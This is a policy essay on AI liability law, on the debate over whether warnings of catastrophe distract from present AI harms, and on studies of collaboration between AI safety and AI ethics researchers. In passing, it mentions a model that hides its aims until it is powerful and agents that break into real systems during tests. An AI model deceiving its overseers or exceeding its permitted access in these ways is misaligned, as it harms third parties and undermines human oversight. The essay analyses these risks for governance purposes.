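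### Would it work in practice?

Judges are unlikely to make such awards under current law. Punitive damages normally require malice or recklessness, and Weil acknowledges there is no precedent for basing them on harm that never happened. He expects legislatures would have to authorise them. Such a statute would still have to satisfy the Constitution, and the US Supreme Court said in 2003 that it would rarely allow punitive damages ten or more times as large as the compensation. The punitive damages in the example are 99 times as large. A government could instead charge developers a fee before release, based on the risk, but this would be regulation, not tort law.

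Juries would also need an estimate of N. Weil suggests that evaluators such as METR list the ways a model could cause a catastrophe. For each one, they would estimate the chance that the model is capable of it and the chance that a capable model would do it, then multiply the two chances together and by the damage. The sum of these results would be a minimum value for N, since the list will be incomplete. The evaluators would have to ignore the near miss, because the developer didn't know about it when it released the model.

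These estimates would be very rough, as METR's doubts about Anthropic's methods suggest. Estimating the chance at 1 in 100,000 instead of 1 in 10,000 would reduce the award from $9.9 billion to $990 million. Weil replies that experts could give juries a reasonable range to choose from. Even an award ten times too small would help by raising the developer's expected payout from $10 million to $109 million.

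Near misses may also be too rare. The punitive damages needed in the example rise quickly as near misses become less likely:

| Chance of a near miss | Punitive damages needed each time |
|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | $2 billion |
| 1 in 10 | $9.9 billion |
| 1 in 50 | $49.5 billion |
| 1 in 200 | $198 billion |

The last award is almost twice what the developer is worth. When the chance is below about 1 in 100, the developer can't pay enough for the method to work. Weil accepts this limitation. It is serious because a model that hides its aims until it is powerful might cause no near misses. The proposal seems better suited to reckless agents that break into real systems than to patient, deceptive ones.

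Large awards could also discourage developers from searching their transcripts for accidents, which Anthropic did, because each accident they find might cost them $9.9 billion. A law could counter this by reducing the award against developers that promptly report an incident themselves and increasing it against those that conceal one.

Weil also wants the law to require liability insurance, with coverage that increases with a model's dangerous capabilities. A developer that underestimates the danger would then have to convince an insurer before training or releasing the model. This could be the most practical part of the proposal, since an insurer might refuse to cover a model without good security even if nobody had ever sued over one. But a smaller version of the same gap would remain for insurers, because a $20 billion policy would cover only 0.2% of $10 trillion in damage. If that damage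 had a 1 in 10,000 chance of happening, the insurer's expected payout would be $2 million. California and New York also generally prohibit insurance against punitive damages, so insurers there generally wouldn't have to pay the awards that are supposed to fill the gap.

Insurers will cover a hazard that has caused very few accidents, as they do with nuclear power. Each American reactor has $500 million of private insurance, and the operators share further losses up to a total of about $16 billion. But Congress capped their liability at roughly that total, so the public bears the risk of any larger loss.

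Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung see tort law mostly as a way to fill gaps until proper regulation arrives. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, replies that liability directly addresses the main problem, that developers put other people at risk. Liability also suits a field where developers know far more than regulators about which precautions work. But Weil concedes, in a post for the Institute for Law & AI, that liability can't handle every danger. For example, if one company's progress makes its rivals hurry and take less care, courts can't sensibly hold the first company liable for the resulting accidents.

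### Useful products and small companies

Critics worry that liability will keep useful products off the market. Suppose a medical chatbot saves 100 lives for every death it causes. The family of the person who died can sue for millions, but the people it saved pay only the subscription price. A company that pays for all the harm and earns only a fraction of the benefit may withdraw the chatbot or make it refuse medical questions, even though the public would be better off with it.

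This happened with vaccines in the 1980s, when lawsuits led several American manufacturers to leave the market. In 1986 Congress set up a fund that compensates injured people without requiring them to prove fault, paid for by a tax on each dose. A similar fund might suit medical chatbots, though it would give developers less reason to be careful unless riskier ones paid more into it. The objection is much weaker for an app that engages 14-year-olds in sexual conversations, or for a model that would help a novice with a pathogen, because the benefits lost are small compared with the possible harm.

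Another objection is that liability favours large companies, which can afford lawyers and survive a few defeats. But a small company can also take greater risks because it has less to lose. A start-up worth $50 million that releases the model in the example faces an expected payout of only $5,000. Mandatory insurance would correct this, but it would exclude start-ups that can't afford the premiums. Requiring insurance only for models with dangerous capabilities would spare most small companies.

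### Liability law in Europe and the United States

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI, as a product. An injured person has to prove a defect, damage and a link between them, but doesn't have to prove carelessness. Courts can order a company to disclose evidence and can presume a defect if it refuses. If the technology is too complex for the claimant to prove a defect or a causal link, courts can also presume it when the claimant shows that it is likely.

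This should help a family like Setzer's, since the directive covers death and medically recognised psychological harm. But discrimination and breaches of privacy don't trigger liability by themselves, so the directive doesn't help an applicant rejected by a biased CV filter. It doesn't provide for punitive damages either, so it leaves Weil's gap open. The proposed AI Liability Directive would have made it easier for such applicants to prove, in claims under national law, that a company's fault caused a harmful decision. The European Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement.

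The United States has no equivalent federal law, but several have been proposed. According to a Senate Judiciary Committee summary, the AI LEAD Act would apply product liability to AI systems and let individuals, states and the federal government sue over defective designs and missing warnings. Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers* adds that companies couldn't use their contracts to avoid this liability, and that victims would have four years to sue after discovering the harm and its cause. A Republican discussion draft from March 2026 would also require developers to prevent foreseeable harm, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026). These two proposals mainly suit present harms, where a victim can sue and a company can pay.

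The draft SAFE AI Act goes further towards addressing catastrophic risk. Three members of Congress, one of them a Republican, announced its outline in November (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026)). The resulting draft would make developers liable when their models take unintended actions that harm third parties (Hashim, Irwin and Ford's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026)). An organisation whose systems an agent broke into during a test could clearly benefit. Setzer's family might not, because he was a user of the chatbot rather than a third party, and the shooter's victims might not either, because a person rather than a model attacked them. The CLAIM Act would also make it easier for third parties to sue developers (Wu's *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (2026)).

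The Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group concerned with catastrophic risk, has written model bills for the states. One would impose strict liability on frontier developers, stop them from passing the cost to their business customers and allow class actions (Future of Life Institute, 2026). States have been reluctant to go this far. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that California's SB 53 lost its liability provisions before it passed.

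Other proposals would protect developers. The federal RISE Act of 2025 would shield them from lawsuits if they published information about how they train and specify their models (VentureBeat, 2025). The Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026) would shield frontier developers from liability for "critical harms", meaning very large harms, unless the developer caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. To qualify, a developer would have to publish a safety protocol and a transparency report, or accept certain European or federal requirements.

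The Illinois bill is close to the opposite of Weil's proposal. It would let a family sue over one death but block suits by thousands of victims if the developer was careless but not reckless. For the $10 trillion catastrophe, the shield would remove little pressure, since the developer in the example expected to pay only $10 million anyway. It would do much more to weaken the incentive to prevent accidents that a company could afford to pay for. If a release has a 1 in 100 chance of causing a $5 billion accident, a developer worth $100 billion expects to pay $50 million under ordinary liability, which is the full expected harm. The shield would reduce that to zero unless the developer was reckless.

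## Whether warnings of catastrophe draw attention away from present harms

Legislatures, foundations and newspapers choose which problems to work on, and critics argue that warnings of catastrophe lead them to give present harms less attention than they deserve. Survey experiments have found little evidence that such warnings make the public care less about present harms. The effect of these warnings on laws, budgets and research is much less clear.

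### The distraction argument

In its simplest form, the argument has three premises:

1. Politicians, funders, researchers and journalists have limited time and money for AI.
2. Warnings of catastrophe take a growing share of both.
3. Present harms lose what catastrophe gains.

If all three are true, the warnings leave people less protected against biased decisions, fraud and loss of privacy.

Joy Buolamwini, who founded the Algorithmic Justice League, said in 2023 that ranking hypothetical harms above existing ones "shifts the flow of valuable resources and legislative attention". Melanie Mitchell, a professor at the Santa Fe Institute, said that concentrating on existential threats "only takes the focus away from things that are really important right now". A *Nature* editorial quoted in *Big bang, low bar* argued that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive".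 *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* makes a version of the argument about poorer countries, criticising rich countries for "minimizing future suffering while remaining ignorant of actual suffering".

Some critics also question the motives behind the warnings. Timnit Gebru, a prominent AI ethics researcher, regards them as a diversion by people who are investing heavily in AI companies. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, replies that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was discussing the danger in 2013, years before he had a company. Alexander also cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics, in which over half saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly severe. These are good reasons to doubt the accusation about motives, but even sincere warnings can draw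 attention away from present harms.

The third premise is the most doubtful. Suppose donors give $10 million a year to work on each kind of harm, and five years later give $60 million for catastrophic risk and $15 million for present harms. The share for present harms has fallen from 50% to 20%, but the people working on them have 50% more money. The warnings reduced their funding only if donors would otherwise have given them more than $15 million. The new money for catastrophic risk might have come from causes unrelated to AI.

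Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, divide the argument differently, asking whether the warnings increase hype and investment, let technology executives dominate policy debates, help companies steer discussion towards the future, and lead politicians to legislate for future AI. They think ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for the investment, since it attracted money and also made people more worried. In response to the claim about executives, they point out that the tobacco and energy industries dominated policy debates by playing risks down. They conclude that the argument is largely unsupported but concede that some distraction is possible. One of them, Risto Uuk, works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on catastrophic risk, so critics may want evidence from elsewhere.

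### Experiments on readers

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) provides the best evidence about the public. It reports three online experiments run in 2024 with 10,800 people in total. The first had 3,000 American participants, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans.

One group read five headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI as a threat to humanity. Another read five about immediate harms, a third read five about benefits, and a control group read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in writing style would not affect the answers. Participants then rated whether AI could cause various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how large their impact would be.

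The headlines about existential risk raised ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and by 0.25 in the third. The table shows their effect on ratings of immediate harms, compared with the control group.

| Rating of immediate harms | Study | Scale | Effect | Adjusted P-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
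| Capability | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Capability | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

A low P-value means that chance alone would rarely produce an effect that large, and researchers usually look for one below 0.05. Hoes and Gilardi adjusted their P-values upwards because they were testing dozens of hypotheses, some of which would have seemed true by luck.

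Six of the seven effects are positive, the opposite of what the distraction argument predicts, though only one is statistically significant. The seventh, a fall of 0.42 in perceived impact in the second study, narrowly missed statistical significance, and the third study didn't reproduce it. Based on a calculation from the published figures, the true effect in the third study was probably between about −0.2 and +0.4, so a fall of 0.42 among Americans is unlikely. But that study included no Britons, so it can't rule out that they reacted differently.

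A far smaller survey experiment, with 82 respondents, varied the order of the questions. People who answered questions about AI safety first expressed more support for policies against AI bias (a standardised effect of 0.23). Asking about bias first had no significant effect on support for AI safety, but with so few respondents, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect. The first result also needs repeating before anyone relies on it.

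Both experiments measured opinions once, shortly after a brief prompt, and months of news coverage might have a different effect. People can also rate every danger nine out of ten on a scale, but a parliamentary committee with 20 days of hearings can't spend 15 on catastrophe and 15 on discrimination. Similarly, an editor with two AI reporters may assign both to a story about extinction, even if readers remain just as worried about fraud.

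The literature review *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) treats Hoes and Gilardi's result as evidence against the claim that warnings of catastrophe distract individuals from present harms, but not against the claim that they distract institutions. It contrasts their work with that of Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential plans for governing AI can make documented harms less visible.

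### Money and political agendas

Some funding for work on present harms grew in 2023, when warnings of extinction first received wide coverage. In 2021 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $570,000 over five years, or $114,000 a year. In August 2023, after the warnings, it gave the group $1.33 million over three years, or about $443,000 a year. Its grants to Gebru's Distributed AI Research Institute rose from about $333,000 a year to $550,000. That November, ten American philanthropies announced more than $200 million for work on present harms but did not say over how many years.

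These grants make an immediate collapse in funding implausible. But they cover only a few organisations and come from foundations that already supported AI ethics, and a foundation may take a year or more to change its priorities. If different donors pay for AI safety, the two fields may not compete for the same grants, though they could still compete for students and government money. Bristow and colleagues report that ethics researchers complain that the AI safety side has been better at recruiting students and getting sympathetic people into influential positions. AI safety researchers dispute this imbalance.

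Research output doesn't settle the matter either, because Silva's count of conference papers misses much of the work on safety.

Evidence from Google searches is mixed. In an analysis of searches from January 2022 onwards, more interest in existential risk was associated with less interest in copyright but more interest in the Algorithmic Justice League. Most of the other effects were too small to distinguish from zero. The analysis also relies on the unlikely assumption that only general interest in AI affected both searches about existential risk and searches about present harms.

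The clearest case of catastrophe taking agenda space from present harms is the UK's AI Safety Summit in November 2023. Three of its four round tables on risks dealt with subjects related to catastrophe, and the fourth covered democracy, civil rights and fairness together. The organisers said that existing international and national processes were better suited to the other harms. Swoboda and colleagues find the emphasis natural for an international meeting, much as a climate summit concentrates on global warming over local air pollution. The emphasis is reasonable only if those other processes deal with the harms left to them.

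The argument has less support in national politics. President Biden's AI order, signed days before the summit, covered bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs as well as the most powerful models. President Trump revoked the whole order in 2025, rather than keeping the protections against catastrophe and dropping those against present harms.

In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on deepfakes and other current problems but vetoed one on catastrophic risk. Swoboda and colleagues use this as evidence against the distraction argument, but that evidence became weaker the following year, when California adopted SB 53, a law on catastrophic risk. The two years together suggest that a legislature can deal with both kinds of harm, at least in successive sessions. The EU's delay of its rules on high-risk uses fits the distraction argument better, although the official reasons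 for the delay were practical.

### The surge of concern in September 2026

In September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a public warning about AI. His post had over 110 million views within days, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). Fortune (2026) reports that a similar post by Jan Leike, when he left OpenAI in 2024, had 6.1 million.

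Few people had expected warnings of extinction to spread so widely. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) had tested messages on 1,063 people and argued in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that public concern rises when campaigners talk about nearer harms, such as lost jobs and damage to mental health. They also wrote that messages about extinction had not led to sustained action. The warnings' spread doesn't refute that, because reading a post is much easier than campaigning.

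If such warnings distract the public, concern about everyday harm should have fallen after September. Two Quinnipiac University polls allow a rough comparison. In March, 55% of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, according to *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). A poll released on 30 September asked the same question, and the figure was 53%. The share expecting more good than harm was 34% both times.

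This is mildly reassuring, but the test is weak. The March poll had a margin of error of 3.3 points. If September's was similar, comparing the two polls could miss a real fall of four points. The question is also too broad. Someone who had stopped thinking about biased hiring and started worrying about extinction would still say that AI will do more harm than good.

In the September poll, 73% of respondents were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. About half (52%) were more concerned about people using AI to harm humanity, while 33% were more concerned about AI agents acting on their own. Harmful use by people includes both present fraud and a future biological attack, so the poll doesn't show whether respondents had present or future harms in mind.

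It is also hard to say how much the surge increased fear of extinction. In March, YouGov found that 41% of Americans were concerned about "a technology" ending the human race, but this can't be compared directly with Quinnipiac's 73% because the questions were worded differently. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* uses a repeated question and shows concern among liberals rising from 42% in 2023 to 61% in 2026, while concern among conservatives barely changed, from 45% to 44%. Much of the increase among liberals may have come before Coxon resigned.

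An earlier pair of polls is more useful because the pollster repeated questions about both kinds of harm. YouGov (2025) found that between March and June 2025, the share of Americans concerned about AI ending the human race rose from 37% to 43%, and the share very concerned about deepfakes rose from 58% to 63%. Changes this small could partly be due to chance, but worries about dependence on technology, creativity and social contact rose too. People's worries about different AI harms seem to rise and fall together, at least over a few months.

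However, voters can worry about AI without making it a priority. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports on a poll of 3,008 American voters that the magazine The Argument conducted before the surge. In that poll, 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% put AI among their two most important issues. A politician who followed voters' priorities might therefore have spent little time on either kind of AI harm.

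It is too early to tell from political action since September whether warnings of catastrophe draw attention away from present harms. The White House accord leaves out discrimination and privacy, while the eight state attorneys general who sued OpenAI in October concentrated on present harms. But officials must have begun work on the accord and the lawsuits before Coxon's post appeared, or very soon afterwards. A better test would compare the bills legislatures pass, and the staff and money regulators assign to each kind of harm, over the next year or two.

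### Shared causes and real trade-offs

Warnings about catastrophe might help people who work on present harms. In the TIME article *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, Brauner and Chan (2023) argue that both problems have some of the same causes. One is that developers don't know how to build systems that reliably do what people intend. For example, a health algorithm referred too few Black patients because it used past spending as a substitute for medical need, and hospitals and insurers had historically spent less on Black patients. Another cause is competition, which pushes companies to release systems before checking them properly. Brauner and Chan recommend independent audits, human oversight of important decisions and more public money for safety research, all of which could reduce both kinds of harm. They were defending their own campaign, since they had helped to collect signatures for a 2023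 statement on extinction risk.

They concede that the work sometimes differs, and some policies force a choice. Limiting advanced AI to a few closely supervised companies might slow a dangerous race, but would also give those companies more power over workers and customers. Keeping advanced chips out of poorer countries might make it easier to track who can train a dangerous model, but hospitals and universities there could lose access to the chips. In a milder example from Swoboda and colleagues, someone worried about present harm may prioritize removing biased and toxic text from training data, while someone worried about extinction may consider it ineffective.

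Testing for catastrophic risks and testing for present harms can compete for time even under a policy that requires both. Suppose a law requires an outside audit of every frontier model for both kinds of harm, and an auditor has 1,000 hours. If fear of catastrophe leads the auditor to spend 950 hours testing for risks from weapons and hidden goals, only 50 remain for discrimination, privacy and self-harm. Legislators could prevent this by setting a minimum amount of testing for each kind of harm.

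## Proposals for common ground between AI safety and AI ethics

A minimum amount of testing for both catastrophic and present harms would protect each from neglect, but someone would still have to design the tests, and researchers in AI safety and AI ethics seldom work together. Several writers have proposed ways to increase collaboration. How much these proposals could achieve depends partly on how far apart the two communities are, and two studies have tried to measure that distance.

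### How often the two communities write papers together

Roytburg and Miller collected 102,329 papers from twelve conferences held between 2020 and 2025. They searched them for 114 keywords typical of AI safety and 102 typical of AI ethics, then had a language model discard papers that were really about something else. This left 6,442 papers, each of which got a score:

safety score = safety keywords matched / all keywords matched

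Each paper gets a score from 0 (pure ethics) to 1 (pure safety). A paper that matches "jailbreaking", "red teaming" and "hate speech" scores 2/3, because two of the three terms are safety terms. Of all the papers, 9.5% score strictly between 0 and 1. Each author gets a score in the same way, from all their papers together.

Among the 4,564 authors with at least two papers, 83.1% of collaborations were between people on the same side. Network researchers call this tendency homophily. The published percentages imply that for every 100 collaborations across the divide, there were about 277 between safety authors and 214 between ethics authors:

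(277 + 214) / (277 + 214 + 100) ≈ 83.1%

If people had chosen their co-authors without regard to field, the figure would have been about half.

Some of this separation follows from the method. A joint paper's keywords count towards each co-author's score, so an ethics researcher who writes about jailbreaking with a safety researcher becomes partly a safety author. Two people with pure and opposite labels can never be co-authors, because any joint paper would match a keyword that gives at least one of them a mixed score. All collaborations across the divide must therefore involve authors with mixed scores. These authors use both vocabularies and make up 51% of the 4,564 regular authors, so the field is less divided than the 83.1% figure suggests.

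The choice of keywords can also misclassify papers. "Explainability", "honesty" and "testing" count as safety, while "transparency" and "content moderation" count as ethics. A paper that helps rejected borrowers understand a credit decision could count as safety research because it contains the word "explainability". Such errors can make an ordinary ethics researcher appear to work in both fields, or assign two people with the same interests to different fields, so it is hard to say whether they overstate or understate the divide.

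Roytburg and Miller also write in their abstract that 5% of papers account for over 85% of the connections between the communities. In their detailed results, which cover authors rather than papers, the best-connected 5% lie on 88.1% of the shortest co-author chains linking a safety researcher to an ethics researcher. When they shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random, the figure was still 86.4%. In most co-authorship networks, a few prolific people provide most of the connections, so the 88.1% figure is weak evidence of anything peculiar to safety and ethics.

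The gap looks moderate in another of their results. Chains of up to five steps connect 23.6% of pairs of safety researchers, 16.9% of pairs with one researcher from each field, and 15.0% of pairs of ethics researchers. An ethics researcher is therefore slightly more likely to be connected this closely to a random safety researcher than to a random colleague in ethics.

### Four ways of dealing with the other field

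People can be close in a network and still ignore each other's work, so it also helps to look at what they write. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, studied 3,555 papers published up to July 2025. About half came from the two main ethics conferences, and the rest were safety papers, including many that laboratories had posted online without submitting to a conference.

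Each paper got two scores from 1 to 4. Engagement is how directly the paper discusses the other field's positions, and integration is how far it combines the concerns of both fields. Counting 3 and 4 as high gives four categories:

| | Low integration | High integration |
|---|---|---|
| High engagement | Radical confrontation: 32 papers | Critical bridging: 59 papers |
| Low engagement | Disengagement: 95.4% of papers | Compartmentalised coexistence: 72 papers |

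A confrontational paper rejects the other field's way of thinking, for example by arguing that fear of extinction obscures harm already done. A coexisting paper covers both sets of concerns without discussing how they fit together. A bridging paper looks for joint work while acknowledging disagreements.

A language model, GPT-6 Luna, assigned the scores. The researchers then scored 272 papers themselves, including all 172 that the model had at first placed outside disengagement. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa:

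kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

If two people agree on 80% of papers and would agree on 60% by chance, kappa is 0.2/0.4 = 0.5. The first comparison gave mediocre kappas of 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for integration. The researchers then read the model's reasons wherever its scores differed from theirs, and changed their own scores if the reasons convinced them. Kappa rose to 0.68 and 0.62, but these figures aren't an independent check because the researchers had seen the model's scores and reasons.

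The number of bridging papers is also uncertain. The researchers checked only 100 of the nearly 3,400 papers that the model had first classed as disengaged. If the model had misclassified two of those 100, then at that rate the full set would contain nearly 70 more engaged papers, compared with the 163 in the study. The great majority of papers would still be disengaged.

But a paper counts as "disengaged" simply by being about something else, even though Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe disengagement as a deliberate refusal to discuss the tensions. A mathematician who proves a theorem about a learning algorithm has no need to discuss biased hiring. It would be more worrying if papers on safeguards that affect both kinds of harm considered only one, but the study doesn't measure that separately.

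Ethics papers were over four times as likely as safety papers to be confrontational (1.48% against 0.34%), while safety papers were more likely to bridge the two fields (2.14% against 1.19%). The bridging papers mostly discussed values, such as whose moral views a model should follow. None of the 59 dealt with making models resist attack, a subject of 20% of the disengaged papers. The fields therefore have the least contact in engineering, where one safeguard is most likely to interfere with another.

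### Five problems for joint research

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh had another model, GPT-6.1 Sol, identify the themes of the 163 engaged papers. From these they derived five opportunities for joint work:

- **What evaluations can prove.** Ethics researchers complain that many benchmarks never define what they measure. Safety researchers have found that a tool meant to detect truthfulness may be detecting the word "not".
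- **How safeguards interact.** Both fields agree that technical protections work only under certain conditions, but each tends to overlook conditions that the other studies.
- **Open models.** Safety papers ask who might misuse published weights, and ethics papers ask who controls AI and who can afford it. A technical proposal would have to answer both.
- **Groups of AI systems.** Systems that are safe separately may fail together, for example because they share a component. Only six of the 163 papers discuss this.
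- **Public oversight of the race between developers.** Audits and enforceable public oversight come up in 13 of the 38 bridging papers from safety but only one of the 21 from ethics.

Studying how two safeguards interact is the most promising of these proposals, because a company that uses both could act on the result immediately. Toxicity filters can penalise harmless speech by minorities, and one group of researchers has proved that training a model to be both private and resistant to manipulated inputs is harder than achieving either alone. There are already a few examples like these, but no systematic study that also records who suffers when safeguards conflict.

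One such study could combine two methods that both use a model's activations: the correction that Karvonen and Marks applied to biased hiring, and the probe that Cunningham and colleagues used to spot dangerous requests. The correction alters the numbers that the probe reads. Researchers would need to test four versions of the same model. The figures here are invented:

| Version | Racial gap in hiring | Dangerous requests answered, out of 100 |
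|---|---|---|
| No safeguards | 11 points | 80 |
| Correction only | 1 point | 80 |
| Probe only | 11 points | 5 |
| Both | 1 point | 9 |

The correction and the probe each work alone, but when both are installed the probe misses nine requests instead of five. The interaction is (9 − 5) − (80 − 80) = 4. A fairness team that tested only the correction and a security team that tested only the probe would both report success. The researchers should also count wrongly refused requests separately for different groups of users.

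The evidence for all five opportunities is that papers in both fields discuss the same themes, which doesn't show that joint research produces better safeguards. The hiring correction is more encouraging because it used a method from safety research to reduce bias. Roytburg and Miller recommend more exchanges of this kind, shared benchmarks that require a model to resist jailbreaks and treat groups fairly at the same time, and conferences where reviewers from both fields judge the same papers.

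### Agreeing on policies, methods or opponents

*Bridging the Gap* (Stix and Maas, 2021) proposes incompletely theorised agreements, an idea from constitutional law. In such an agreement, people support the same measure for different reasons and postpone the argument about the reasons. This requires less agreement than joint research, for which people must at least agree on what the problem is. It makes sense when the argument won't end soon and the practical problem is urgent. Countries with very different philosophies adopted the Universal Declaration of Human Rights in this way.

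Stix and Maas suggest four areas where the AI safety and AI ethics communities could agree on policy for different reasons: norms for publishing research that criminals could misuse, limits on military AI, protection of public debate from disinformation, and protection of citizens from hidden surveillance and manipulation. A rule on disinformation, for example, could appeal both to someone worried about next year's election and to someone who thinks a confused society would handle advanced AI badly.

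Stix and Maas support the proposal with two historical cases. Scientists who agreed on opposing missile defences helped to bring about the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, whereas a public quarrel between two leading figures in 2003 turned the debate about nanotechnology into a caricature. These cases are suggestive, but a few examples selected by Stix and Maas can't show that divided communities generally have less influence.

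Another proposal is to borrow the methods of ordinary risk management. A chemical company facing both frequent small spills and a remote threat to its whole business would estimate the likelihood and impact of each, then decide whether to tolerate the risk, reduce it, pass it to someone else or stop the activity. Applying this to AI would at least show where people disagree, though their estimates might differ enormously. If one person puts the chance of a million deaths at 1 in 1,000 and another puts it at 1 in 10 million, their estimates of expected deaths are 1,000 and 0.1. Some ethics researchers also regard the choice of which risks to quantify as political, so they would object to the exercise from the start.

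Häggström (2024), in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, proposes that the two fields treat accelerationists, who worry more about overregulation than about AI, as a common opponent. Häggström, a mathematician whose sympathies are mostly with AI safety, admits that other alliances are possible. In a public debate in 2023, the accelerationist Yann LeCun and the ethics researcher Melanie Mitchell argued together that AI poses no existential risk. The philosopher Émile Torres argues that AI safety and accelerationism both grew out of techno-optimist movements, and that safety researchers will join the race to build advanced AI as soon as they believe they can control the result. Häggström finds some support for this in the behaviour of the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, who signed a warning about extinction from AI and kept racing.

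Häggström also suggests that safety researchers talk less about the distant future. Many have argued that extinction would prevent vast numbers of future lives. That can make the danger sound remote, and someone who doubts the argument may still care about the people alive now.

AI safety and AI ethics advocates could also unite against a broader common opponent, concentrated power, and demand outside scrutiny of AI companies. A few of these companies make decisions that affect everyone, the argument goes, and this causes harm whether their systems turn out to be stupid or superintelligent. But the power of a few AI companies is a poor explanation for some present harms. Michigan's own unemployment agency ran the software that falsely accused people of fraud, and small vendors sell many CV filters. The alliance would also split over safeguards that themselves concentrate power, such as Anthropic's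 decision to give Claude Mythos Preview only to organisations it had chosen.

| Proposal | What people would share | What they could still dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Stix and Maas | A specific policy | The reasons for it |
| Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh | A research problem | Values and priorities |
| Risk management | A way of comparing dangers | The estimates |
| Häggström | Opposition to unrestrained development | Which harm is worse |
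| Opposition to concentrated power | A view of who causes the harm | How capable AI will become |

### The coalition against a federal ban on state AI laws

An attempt at federal preemption, in which federal law overrides state law, was close to a real test of Stix and Maas's approach. In May 2025 a US House committee approved a provision that would have blocked enforcement of nearly all state and local AI laws for ten years. It threatened New York City's hiring audits and would also have blocked later laws on catastrophic risk, such as California's SB 53.

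On 19 May a large group of organisations wrote to Congress to oppose a provision that would preempt state AI laws. National Consumer Law Center's *Opposition to Federal Preemption of State AI Laws* (2025) acknowledged that the signatories would disagree about other parts of the bill, but said that on this provision "we are united". They could cite biased health care decisions, chatbots that encouraged children to harm themselves, and AI help with biological weapons without having to say which mattered most.

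In July the Senate voted 99–1 to remove the provision. Supporters tried again in November, when President Trump asked Congress to put a ban on state AI laws in the annual defence bill (Insurance Journal's *Dozens of State Attorneys General Urge Congress Not to Block AI Laws*, 2025). The advocacy group Demand Progress gathered more than 250 organisations against the ban, including parents' groups, unions, artists and environmentalists (Demand Progress' *250+ Orgs to Congress*). Attorneys general from 36 states, in both parties, sent their own letter opposing it (National Association of Attorneys General's *Bipartisan Coalition of 36 State Attorneys General Opposes Federal Ban*, 2025). In December, groups that protect whistleblowers joined the opposition, arguing that insiders had helped win state safeguards by exposing AI's worst risks (Transparency International U.S.'s *Opposition to Federal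 Preemption of State AI Laws*, 2025). Congress left the ban out of the defence bill.

The published lists of signers show how far the two communities worked together. The table compares the May 2025 letter with Demand Progress' *Opposition to Federal Preemption of State AI Laws within the NDAA* (2025), from November, and a letter that Tech Oversight (2026) organised the following May. The first three organisations in the table research present harms, and the others campaign at least partly on the risks of advanced AI.

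| Organisation | May 2025 | November 2025 | May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distributed AI Research Institute | Signed | Signed | – |
| Data & Society | Signed | Signed | – |
| AI Now Institute | – | Signed | – |
| Encode AI | Signed | Signed | Signed |
| Americans for Responsible Innovation | Signed | – | – |
| Alliance for Secure AI | – | Signed | – |
| Future of Life Institute | – | – | Signed |

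People and groups from both sides, including the institute that Timnit Gebru founded, signed the same letters. But only Encode AI signed all three letters, and the Future of Life Institute never signed the same letter as any of the three research institutes. A missing name doesn't prove disagreement, since different organisers may have approached different groups. But the alliance was loose, and most of its members belonged to neither research community.

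Supporters of preemption also had a reasonable argument, since a start-up with five employees can hardly follow fifty different state laws. In January 2026 a rival coalition asked for a temporary override of certain state AI laws, so that companies would face one predictable standard while Congress wrote a national framework (Americans for Prosperity's *Urging Federal Preemption of Certain State Laws and Regulations* (2026)).

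The alliance faced a harder test that spring, when Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat who had helped to defeat the first ban, was negotiating with the Republican Jay Obernolte. The Tech Oversight letter urged her to abandon the talks, but the two published a draft on 4 June. According to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026), the draft would have frozen state laws on AI development for three years, but also required audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind twice a year. People mainly worried about catastrophe might have accepted that trade, leaving the rest of the coalition to oppose the freeze alone.

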